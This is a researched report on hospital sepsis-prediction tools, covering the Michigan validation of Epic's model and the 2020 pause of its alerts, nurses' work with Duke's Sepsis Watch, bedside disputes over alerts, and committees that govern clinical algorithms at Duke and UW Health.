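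At Michigan the model gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, the kidney specialist who chaired the governance committee, told Piatek that the score is meant to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's wards used an alert threshold of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. A threshold that low produces many false alarms. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis within six hours.

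### The 2021 validation

Singh's committee post led to his interest in the model, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Michigan had licensed the model, which Epic told customers was highly accurate, but nobody independent of the company had checked this. Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues used the records of 27,697 adults, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, to compare the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At Michigan's threshold, the results were as follows.

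| | Score reached 6 | Score stayed below 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and 843 of those (12%) involved sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with about 15 patients chosen at random.

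Unlike these figures, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the sepsis model, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

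An alert is useful only if it adds to what staff already know, and the model did worse on this measure. The researchers counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 did not receive timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment was late. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 40%, or about 680, did not receive timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged only about one in five of the patients whom staff were slow to treat.

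### Epic's reply

Epic told Jercich (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. The company thought a threshold of 6 was right for a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, but too low for ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases at 6 and would have missed more. Raising the threshold also could not have improved the AUC, and 6 was within the range that Epic recommended.

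Epic made a better point when it said the model would probably have caught the 183 patients in real use. If a nurse took ten minutes to check each flagged patient, the checks would take a little over six hours of nursing time for each of the 183. Given how often sepsis kills, that could be worth it on a ward with those hours to spare. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Hospitals that don't use the model often use something cruder. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the director said that, by Epic's own analysis, the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than a common scoring method.

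Most of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had trained the first version on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing practices differ between hospitals and that clinicians miss cases. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, the federal public health agency, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not say that Epic had miscalculated. According to the University of Michigan IHPI, Singh attributed the gap between the two AUC figures to these choices.

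Michigan's choice of timing seems better for an early warning. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A later study at the university tested the model using only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, and found that its accuracy was no better than chance, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

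Epic has since adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction as well as a suspected infection. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company said that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". This is consistent with the dates, since the data for that model came from 2013 to 2015 and the definition from 2016. But Epic did not release the model until 2018.

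### The revised model

The 2021 figures are for a version that Epic has since replaced. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently alongside it.

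Michigan had the lowest AUC of the four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases there, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, again about one in eight. So the workload for each true case has hardly changed since the first test, but the model now finds 60% of cases, up from 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included emergency department patients.

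The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour with no blood count available, because Version 2 cannot make reliable predictions that early without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of the total. Whether they should count is debatable, since an early warning can do little for someone already septic on arrival.

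The researchers tested version 2 after it had gone live, which may have inflated its results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to help identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small. They did not study whether the new version saves lives.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Those still using version 1 cannot assume that Michigan's result applies to them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of version 1 with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals found that version 1 performed worse where sepsis, cancer and other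 serious illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* points out that the publication of the Michigan test placed no specific duty, with a deadline, on Epic or on the hospitals using the model.

### Pausing the alerts in April 2020

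Michigan's committee had stopped the alerts more than a year before the validation appeared. When COVID-19 patients began to arrive in the spring of 2020, nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", in Singh's words. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, attributes the decision to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee.

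In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues attribute the extra alerts to dataset shift, which means that a model performs worse because the patients or data it is used on no longer match those its developers used. Before the pandemic, fever in a hospital patient was a reasonable clue to bacterial sepsis, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of COVID-19. They therefore call the extra alerts "spurious".

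A larger study by Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. It compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%.

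The cancelled operations explain part of the increase in the share, since the patients who stayed away were mostly healthier than those who remained. They can't explain the increase in total alerts, because having fewer patients would not produce more alerts. Either the hospitals had more seriously ill patients, or the model was flagging COVID-19 as sepsis, or both. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, so their count can't be used to tell these explanations apart. They thought even correct alerts could be disruptive when staff were stretched, and that hospitals' responses, designed for bacterial sepsis, might not suit COVID-19 patients.

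That is a good argument for the pause whether or not the model had become less accurate. But the pause may have harmed patients with bacterial sepsis, who lost whatever protection the alerts gave them. None of these studies measured the pause's effect on patients.

The committee acted on what nurses told it, without waiting for a formal study. Both the accuracy test and the 24-hospital count came out the following year. Relying on the nurses' reports was sensible because the hospital could reverse a wrong decision within days. It also gave ward nurses more influence over the tool than they usually have over a sepsis alert for a single patient, which can be hard for them to override.

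Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, but the hospital later went back to it. All four health systems in the 2026 evaluation used version 1 to send alerts until they installed version 2, which Michigan did in November 2024. The hospital was therefore relying on the old version more than three years after its own researchers had published an AUC of 0.63. Dependence on the alerts may be one reason. The researchers who conducted the 2026 evaluation would have preferred to test both versions silently, but could not because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care". Strong evidence against a tool may not be enough to remove it once a hospital has built its routines around the alerts and has nothing better to replace them.

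### The Clinical Intelligence Committee

Michigan set up its Clinical Intelligence Committee in 2018, making it one of the first academic medical centres with a body to govern clinical AI, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *A crash course in AI*. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* names a chair who served after Singh, so the committee's rules may have been different in 2020.

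Under this charter, anyone who wants to introduce an AI tool for patient care or hospital operations should first seek the committee's endorsement. A co-chair meets the requester and checks whether the hospital or its vendors already have something similar and whether suitable data exist to test the tool. The committee may then have the model run in the background for six months before deciding whether staff should see the results. Endorsement requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of the nine voting units represented.

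This gives each unit that attends a veto over new tools. Nursing informatics is one of the nine, along with ethics, radiology informatics and the IT department, while pharmacy has seats but no vote. The units with votes are mostly informatics and management offices, and no seat is reserved for ward staff. A ward nurse with a complaint therefore relies on someone else to raise it, as happened in 2020.

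The Clinical Intelligence Committee's practical power comes from IT seeking its guidance before committing staff or money to an AI tool. This makes it harder for departments to go around the committee, which some of the radiology committees feared would happen to them. The committee has no budget of its own for this work. If a tool needs extra money, the request goes to a separate IT operations committee, and the Clinical Intelligence Committee can only make a recommendation.

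The charter gives the committee the power to "endorse or defer" a tool, but lists no power to switch one off and no procedure for withdrawing an endorsement. The events of April 2020 show that the committee could switch a tool off in practice, at least in an emergency and with a chair who knew the model well. If the hospital applied the unanimity rule to withdrawing an endorsement too, a single member could keep a failing tool in use.

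### What other hospitals would need

Access to data was probably the easiest part of the test for other hospitals to match. Every hospital that runs the sepsis model has its own patients' records, and Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators can see the model's full formula and inputs on their systems. Using those records to test the model takes more skill, because someone has to extract the scores, choose a definition of sepsis, work out when each case began and discard the scores that came too late to help. The dispute with Epic showed that those choices can make the difference between a respectable result and a poor one.

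Michigan had people to do this. The committee's charter commits the hospital's quality analytics and IT reporting groups to obtaining and analysing data for it, and by the autumn of 2023 the health system had more than 160 AI research projects under way. Singh had 11 co-authors on the 2021 validation, including two registered nurses. Four of the 11, including the chief nursing information officer and a quality department representative, are on the committee's current list of members, so some of the people who could evaluate the model could also act on the results.

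Research posts also gave them a reason to do the work. A professor who tests a vendor's model can publish the result, which is part of the job. A doctor at an ordinary community hospital would usually have to fit the same months of testing around patients, with little professional reward. An editorial published with the 2021 validation argued that health systems should support data scientists to evaluate such models, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. Some hospitals have no analysts to spare for this.

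Michigan's arrangement has also continued without its best-known member, Singh, whom UC San Diego Health recruited as its chief health AI officer (Health Data Management, *UC San Diego Health seeks to better manage AI integration*, 2024). Michael Burns, an anaesthetist who also holds several informatics and research posts, now chairs the committee (University of Michigan Medical Affairs Advisory Committee, *Medical Affairs Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The committee's data science lead, Sean Meyer, is an author of the 2026 evaluation. In the radiology departments that depended on volunteers, the work could have ended if one enthusiast left.

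Even so, Michigan does not fully control the software. The same minutes record a March 2025 discussion of how difficult Epic can be to customise, and the observation that hospitals have more control over AI systems they build themselves. Few hospitals could build their own sepsis model, and those that can't test Epic's are the least likely to be able to build one.

Other hospitals could copy the pause much more easily than the validation. A hospital can count its alerts each week without deciding who had sepsis, and a sudden jump is a good reason to ask nurses what is happening. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI tools at a large healthcare organisation and found that simple operational signals, such as missing or late data, gave earlier warning of trouble than checks against patients' outcomes. A small hospital could collect such figures with little statistical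 expertise. It would also have to decide in advance who may tell IT to stop the alerts, and who will watch for sepsis while they are off.

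## Sepsis alerts and the ranking of nurses and doctors

The nurses at Michigan complained about a sepsis alert that other people had chosen. At Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, nurses were the main users of the hospital's own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, from its launch in November 2018. They monitored risk scores for every patient in the emergency department and phoned the doctors about those who seemed most at risk. The doctors outranked them, worked in another part of the hospital and often had never met them.

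### From score to phone call

Duke had already tried automatic warnings, with poor results, and staff dismissed most of them. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier system showed pop-ups more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of them. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) gives a lower figure, reporting that nurses dismissed 63.4%.

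In 2016 a group of frontline doctors proposed a new attempt at sepsis alerts to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), an in-house team that builds and tests projects suggested by staff. Duke Health paid for the project, and the team trained a deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers, on about 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour the model estimates how likely each patient is to meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Its developers made no deliberate effort to explain individual scores.

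They gave the tool to the rapid response nurses, who have critical care experience and go to deteriorating patients elsewhere in the hospital. Emergency doctors had no time to watch another screen, and watching for deterioration was already these nurses' job. The nurse on duty opened an iPad app that showed each emergency patient as a coloured card. A black card meant the patient already met the sepsis criteria. Red meant high risk (a score above 60%), orange medium and yellow low.

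For every black or red card, the nurse read the patient's record and then phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for that patient. If the attending thought the patient did not need sepsis treatment, the nurse moved the card to a "screened" page. If the attending agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse moved the card to a "treatment" page and began to track the bundle, the standard set of sepsis tests and treatments. The nurse phoned again if an item was overdue.

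This chasing was a large part of the tool's purpose. Since 2015, Medicare has required American hospitals to report how often they complete the bundle, which can take dozens of steps in six hours. Duke's clinicians believed that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses.

At the red threshold, one flagged patient in five went on to develop sepsis. That is somewhat better than the one in eight at Michigan with Epic's model, although the two hospitals defined sepsis differently. Still, a nurse who phoned a doctor about five red cards could expect four to be false alarms. Each call interrupted someone who outranked the nurse and had usually seen the patient when the nurse had not.

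### Repair work

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how the hospital integrated the tool. Data & Society, an American research institute, published their report, *Repairing Innovation*, in 2020. Their fieldwork included 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish's funding came from outside Duke, but she wrote a paper about the project with its developers.

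Duke's sepsis alerts were unusual because a nurse looking at a screen would raise a diagnosis with a doctor who was treating the patient and had not asked for advice. One nurse recalled thinking "Are you kidding me?" on learning that nurses would be calling the attendings. Hao, in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, describes the arrangement as a "complete reversal" of the usual chain of command. This overstates the change, since nurses phone doctors about patients every day and the doctors at Duke still made the decision.

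Elish and Watkins use the term "repair work" for mending the relationships and routines that a new technology disrupts. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of it. Head nurses held informal pizza parties to build enthusiasm for the tool. The nurses on duty learned the doctors' schedules and avoided calling just before a shift change. When they called, they asked how the doctor was, partly out of politeness and partly to find out whether it was a bad moment.

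Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven attendings between January and April 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. One nurse described a typical call to a doctor. She would introduce herself, name the patient, and mention the cough that had brought him in and the tests already under way before asking whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. She gave these details to show that she had read the record and that this wasn't a "cold call".

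The nurses also saved up patients to discuss several at once. Hao reports that they settled on one call a day, which is hard to reconcile with how soon sepsis began at Duke, on average about two hours after admission. The nurses Sandhu interviewed described a looser habit of grouping patients by area of the department. Even so, grouping calls meant some patients waited. Nurses sometimes delayed calling until more test results had arrived, because they felt uncomfortable raising sepsis with little information. An attending busy with a resuscitation might be unavailable for an hour or two.

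These delays could be dangerous. According to American Nurse (2021), deaths from septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, increase by 7% to 8% for every hour that antibiotics are late. Most patients with a red card did not have sepsis, so the average harm from a delayed call was much smaller. But the delays, which kept doctors willing to answer the phone, used up some of the time gained from the model's early predictions.

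Data & Society describes the nurses' work as often hidden and undervalued. Elish and Watkins blame the way the AI field gives credit to those who start projects and build theories, "typically elite and masculine forms of work". Another, more ordinary reason is that the designers had not planned for the nurses to read the full record before calling. The nurses added that step themselves, and the app had no feature for recording the effort or tact that went into a call.

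The hospital's results could also hide the nurses' work. DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™* reports that the share of patients who received the three-hour bundle doubled during the six-month pilot, compared with the average for the previous two years. The pilot had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from the model, the nurses' calls or everyone's extra attention to sepsis. According to Royer's (2020) summary of their report, also titled *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls had helped mainly by keeping sepsis in the doctors' minds. If so, a hospital that copied the model but sent its alerts straight to doctors would leave out much of what worked.

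The nurses did get some recognition. The implementation team showed them data on the programme's success, and several told Sandhu that they were proud of the new role. One preferred it to physical work on the unit because it let her use her mind "in a different way". But HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, which summarises reporting by the health news site STAT, describes repair work as difficult, emotional and harmful to nurses' well-being. One nurse told Sandhu that hospitals should recruit people who wanted the job rather than make it compulsory.

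### What the nurses could decide

Duke required the nurses to phone about every red card. This helped them more than permission to call would have, because a nurse who phones a senior doctor on her own initiative has to justify the interruption, while a nurse who is required to call can point to her instructions. The nurses were also responsible for following up, so an attending who had agreed to treat a patient could expect to hear from the nurse again.

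Sendak and colleagues report a "clear directive" that the nurses could not diagnose or treat patients on their own. They could not close a case either, so a nurse who had read the record of a patient with a red card and was sure the score was wrong still had to phone the doctor before moving the card. Duke later dropped the call requirement for cases where the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This spared both sides some pointless conversations, but the exemption depended on the doctor's decision. In Kroezen and colleagues' terms for nurse prescribing, the nurses had something like advisory jurisdiction, meaning that they had a say but no control.

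The nurses had to earn most of their remaining influence in each conversation, and some did not press the doctors hard. "I don't try to argue with them," one told Sandhu, because the doctors knew the patient and she was looking at a computer screen. Another said it would be hard to escalate a case by telling a doctor to start antibiotics, since the emergency doctors did not know the nurses or understand their role. She thought working physically in the department would have made a difference, so in her account distance held her back as much as rank did.

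The nurses' calls may have influenced doctors more than the nurses' rank did. Early on, some doctors asked whether Sepsis Watch was connected with lawsuits. They feared a malpractice claim if they decided against treatment after a call and the patient then developed sepsis. One attending imagined "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down, and thought the feeling of being watched had made the department more vigilant. Doctors who distrusted a particular score still reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner.

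Doctors also saw faults in the model. One said that ordering blood cultures almost always led to a call about an hour later, which suggested that the score partly reflected the doctor's suspicion. University of Michigan researchers later raised a similar problem with Epic's first model. Another doctor had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call from Sepsis Watch. The nurses couldn't answer these criticisms on the phone because they didn't know why a card was red either.

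A nurse at Duke had little power over an attending's decision about one patient, but the nurses as a group helped to change the tool and the rules for using it through a governance committee that met every month during the pilot. The committee included leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, IT and the innovation team, and according to DIHI the rapid response nurses sat in and helped to lead the redesign. The committee made several changes to the workflow after hearing nurses' feedback from the first month, and a new version of the app followed in February 2019. The model's one-page fact sheet lists concerns among clinical staff about how people are using the model as a reason to stop using it.

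The evidence for this comes mostly from people with a stake in the project. Several of Sandhu's co-authors are named inventors of the model, which Duke has licensed to a company. Department leaders invited the interviewees, and four of the 15 had helped to develop Sepsis Watch. The interviews still include many complaints, particularly from the doctors, which makes them more credible.

### Two nurses who doubted an alert

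Nurses in many other hospitals receive sepsis alerts at the bedside, with a protocol for what to do next. In 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Lisa Bannon of the *Wall Street Journal* about one such alert, which had flagged one of her patients for sepsis. The patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white cell count as an infection does, and Beebe was sure the alert was wrong.

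She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, although every needle carries a small risk of infection.

Beebe's choice to follow the alert is understandable even if it was probably wrong. The patient would have a blood test and Beebe might face no consequences, whereas ignoring a correct alert could lead to the patient's death and damage her career. There was also a medical reason for the protocol's caution. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, so these patients are at high risk of sepsis and most need early treatment, but the usual signs can be hard to read in them.

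*AI enters the exam room*, published in Scientific American in 2026, describes a case from a few years earlier in which Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused to do what a sepsis alert required. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to take the patient to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

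Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing. He warned that her body might not be able to get rid of the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart's dispute was with a more senior nurse, whose rank had made the alert an order. A doctor, who outranked them both, backed Hart, and this cancelled the order. The outcome also depended on the doctor happening to be close enough to hear.

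Each story is one person's account. The spokesperson for Hart's hospital would not comment on the case, but said AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. The doctor's choice suggests Hart's worry was reasonable, though nobody can know what the fluids would have done. Beebe was also a representative of the California Nurses Association, a union that campaigns on hospital AI, so she has an interest in how people see such tools, but also more experience than most nurses of how the hospital responds to objections.

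Beebe used her union role when UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Before the hospital brought it to her unit in 2023, she asked for a formal discussion, which the union's contract entitled her to. Nurses wanted to know how well the device worked on different body types and how fast they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers and seemed to see the questions as resistance to technology.

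UC Davis dropped the device after about a year. The hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors, and Beebe said nurses had been noticing the sickest patients' problems much faster. The two explanations are compatible, but neither shows that the nurses' objections influenced the decision. Beebe needed a doctor's permission to act on her judgement when she doubted a sepsis alert at the bedside, though as a union representative she could at least require managers to meet her.

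### Research on rank and speaking up

Single stories can't show how often rank keeps people quiet. For *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson looked for a pattern by surveying staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units, which treat premature or seriously ill newborns. All the units were taking part in projects to improve care. The survey measured psychological safety, the belief that a person can ask questions, admit mistakes or disagree without being punished or embarrassed.

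Members of higher-status professions felt safer, with doctors scoring above nurses, and nurses above respiratory therapists, who manage patients' breathing support. Status and safety were less closely linked where leaders invited others' views and showed that they valued them, which Nembhard and Edmondson call leader inclusiveness. Teams that felt safer were also more engaged in improving care.

A survey of this kind can't prove that the leaders' behaviour caused the difference, since people who already feel safe may think better of their leaders. Neonatal teams also work side by side for months, and those surveyed had joined an improvement project. The Duke nurses were phoning strangers, so a friendly attending could do less for them. But the hospital could get leaders to vouch for the calls. When many emergency doctors did not know about Sepsis Watch in its first weeks, the department's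 medical and nursing directors both sent further messages about it.

*It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study conducted with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect doctors' compliance with the sepsis process. The question matters for patients and for how hospitals assign credit. Hospitals often treat completion of the sepsis bundle as a measure of the doctors who order it, but if a nurse's response changes what a doctor does, the nurse is partly responsible for the score, whether it is good or poor.

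Hospitals also differ over who should see an alert first. A trial registry entry reproduced by Syfrah describes a randomised trial comparing alerts sent to nurses, prescribers, both or neither. The main measure is whether the patient receives a set of early tests and an antibiotic within three hours of the first alert. Unlike Duke's before-and-after figures, a trial like this can separate the effect of alerting nurses from that of alerting doctors.

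Rank can shape an AI tool well before it issues its first alert. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that he had staffed his data science team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing them when they disagree with doctors. The chief nursing officer was one of the most senior nurses in the organisation, and a ward nurse with the same complaint might not have reached him.

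### The case for protocols and sign-off

The rules that Beebe and Hart ran into exist because hospitals fail to treat many patients with sepsis properly. Sandhu cites a national figure that 49% of American patients with sepsis receive the recommended care. A protocol requires a tired or inexperienced nurse to act on signs that are easy to explain away. If every nurse could set an alert aside on instinct, some would be right, as Hart seems to have been, and others would dismiss the early signs of a fatal infection.

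A large trial called SCREEN supports this argument. According to Critical Care Reviews, its alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. On the wards where the alerts were switched on, both nurses and doctors saw them, along with prompts to escalate and a structured assessment. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, who ran the trial in Saudi Arabia, reported in 2024 that deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alerts. A standard response to an alert can evidently save lives, but the trial did not test whether nurses should need permission to depart from that response.

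Medical sign-off protects patients from the opposite error, unnecessary treatment. At Duke, four out of five red cards were false alarms, and without a doctor's check some of those patients might have received antibiotics or large volumes of fluid. According to the American Medical Association, a Johns Hopkins tool produced alerts on nearly 32,000 cases at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, leaving roughly 17,500 alerts that they evaluated but did not confirm.

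A doctor's sign-off can be required either to start treatment or to stop it. At Duke, a doctor had to agree before treatment began. Infection Control Today (2026) describes a similar rule at Goshen Health, where a unit secretary takes each alert to the doctor or other provider in charge, and the nurse starts the bundle only if that person still suspects sepsis. Under the rule that Beebe described, the protocol applied automatically and the nurse needed a doctor's agreement to stop it. The doctor was therefore checking the nurse rather than the software, and the alert stood if no doctor was available.

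The second arrangement is faster when the alert is right, but a hospital can get that speed without making nurses seek permission to disagree. In the organisation that American Nurse describes, a sepsis nurse checks whether the patient meets the criteria and, if so, the bundle starts within an hour. This relies on a nurse's judgement more than Duke did, and it avoids the wait for a busy attending. It also needs a nurse with the training and time to check, whereas Goshen's version needs only a secretary who is always at the desk.

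Some parts of the bundle are also riskier than others. A blood test does little harm to most patients, so it is reasonable for a nurse to start one because of an alert. Rapid fluids can be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, so a nurse's objection to them is a good reason to pause and fetch a doctor. Some American nurses have since won contract language that protects their use of clinical judgement. Hart's patient would also have needed a doctor obliged to come within minutes when a nurse refuses, since treatment for low blood pressure cannot wait the hour or two that Duke's nurses sometimes spent trying to reach an attending.

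## Duke Health and UW Health: committees that review clinical algorithms

The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch could get it changed partly because the tool had its own governance committee during the pilot. A hospital with dozens of AI tools cannot easily give each one a monthly meeting of department leaders. Duke Health, which runs Duke University's hospitals and clinics, and UW Health, its counterpart at the University of Wisconsin, have set up permanent committees that review clinical algorithms for the whole organisation. Both can draw on a university's statisticians, lawyers and data scientists, which makes them favourable settings for this kind of committee.

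### Duke's register and checkpoints

Duke calls its programme Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Anyone with an electronic algorithm that may affect patient care at Duke must register it, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers models that learn from data, formulas that clinicians have agreed on, and tools that follow published guidelines. This wide scope is sensible because a simple formula can send nurses as many false alarms as a neural network. It also stops a department from avoiding review by arguing that its tool isn't AI.

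Duke's programme was managing 52 algorithms by May 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. Hussein, Zink and colleagues still gave that figure in February 2026, in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. They compared 29 publications on governing AI in health care, and only Duke's and one other covered all seven subjects they looked for, from committee structure to monitoring. Covering every subject in a publication is weak evidence that the checkpoints work, but it makes Duke's programme a good example of the full design.

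*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the four phases a tool goes through. In the first, model development, the team tests the model on the records of past patients. In the second, silent evaluation, the model runs in shadow mode on current patients. Duke Health calls the last two phases demonstration and deployment. Checks on a tool that Duke buys begin when the hospital selects it and continue while it is in use.

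As a tool gets closer to patients, reviewers need to know whether it is accurate and whether staff can use it. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence that a team can offer at this point in a shortened review, including a training plan, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet about the model, with instructions for staff on how to open it. Reviewers may also require a research protocol approved by Duke's institutional review board, which protects research participants.

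The same form asks teams to document changes to a model's inputs, interface, recommended threshold or intended use if the changes might affect how regulators treat the model. A Duke nurse's request for a higher alert threshold would probably require documentation, even if everyone on the ward agreed that the current setting was too low.

Registration also helps settle who is accountable for a tool. Duke AI Health lists "model ownership & accountability" among the benefits of registration, and the team behind a model has to present it to the committee. In many of the radiology departments that Ganesh and colleagues studied, nobody had agreed who should monitor a tool. Naming an owner solves that problem, but the owner may also be the tool's keenest supporter, as in some of those departments, so other people need to check what the owner reports.

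Duke has a large team to review clinical algorithms. At the time of the 2022 article, the committee's co-chairs were Michael Pencina, a vice dean for data science, and Eric Poon, the chief health information officer. Three subcommittees deal with regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. The programme also appears to have full-time staff, which volunteer committees lack, including a director and a lead for evaluation and governance. The university's clinical research institute provides operational support.

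Other health systems have also found that such committees take a lot of resources to run. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024) brought together six American health systems that had set up AI governance in the previous few years, and all six reported this, although they organised the work in different ways.

### How UW Health came to have a committee

UW Health set up a separate workgroup for each of its first AI tools and added a committee later, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022). Physicians, nurses, data scientists, IT staff and others tested each tool on UW Health's own patients, including particular demographic groups. They also examined which items in the patient record the tool used and whether its output suited the work it was meant to support.

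Liao and colleagues, who all worked at the university or the health system, sort the difficulties they met into three domains. The clinical domain covers patients, clinicians and other front-line users, who need a safe tool that they can understand and act on. The operational domain covers the managers and IT and informatics staff who have to fit the tool into the hospital's routines and support it. The leadership domain covers the executives who control strategy and resources.

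The clinical and operational domains needed more attention early on, and the workgroups handled them fairly well. For leadership, the hospital at first had only an executive sponsor for each tool, or a steering committee for large projects. This became inadequate as the number of tools grew. A sponsor could endorse a sepsis model without knowing what standard another group had applied to a model for predicting falls, and nobody had an overview of all the tools.

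UW Health then created the Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee. It sets common principles, decides which proposals to take forward and commissions a sub-committee to examine each one. The old workgroups became sub-committees that report to it. The committee reports to existing clinical and informatics leaders, so executives can see all the clinical AI it oversees.

Liao and colleagues write that they "would likely have been unable to justify" their current institutional committee without several existing tools that needed oversight. But Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, tell hospital leaders to form a governance committee before they select or pilot any AI tool. A clinician who requests this at a hospital with no AI tools is asking executives to fund a committee before there is anything for it to oversee.

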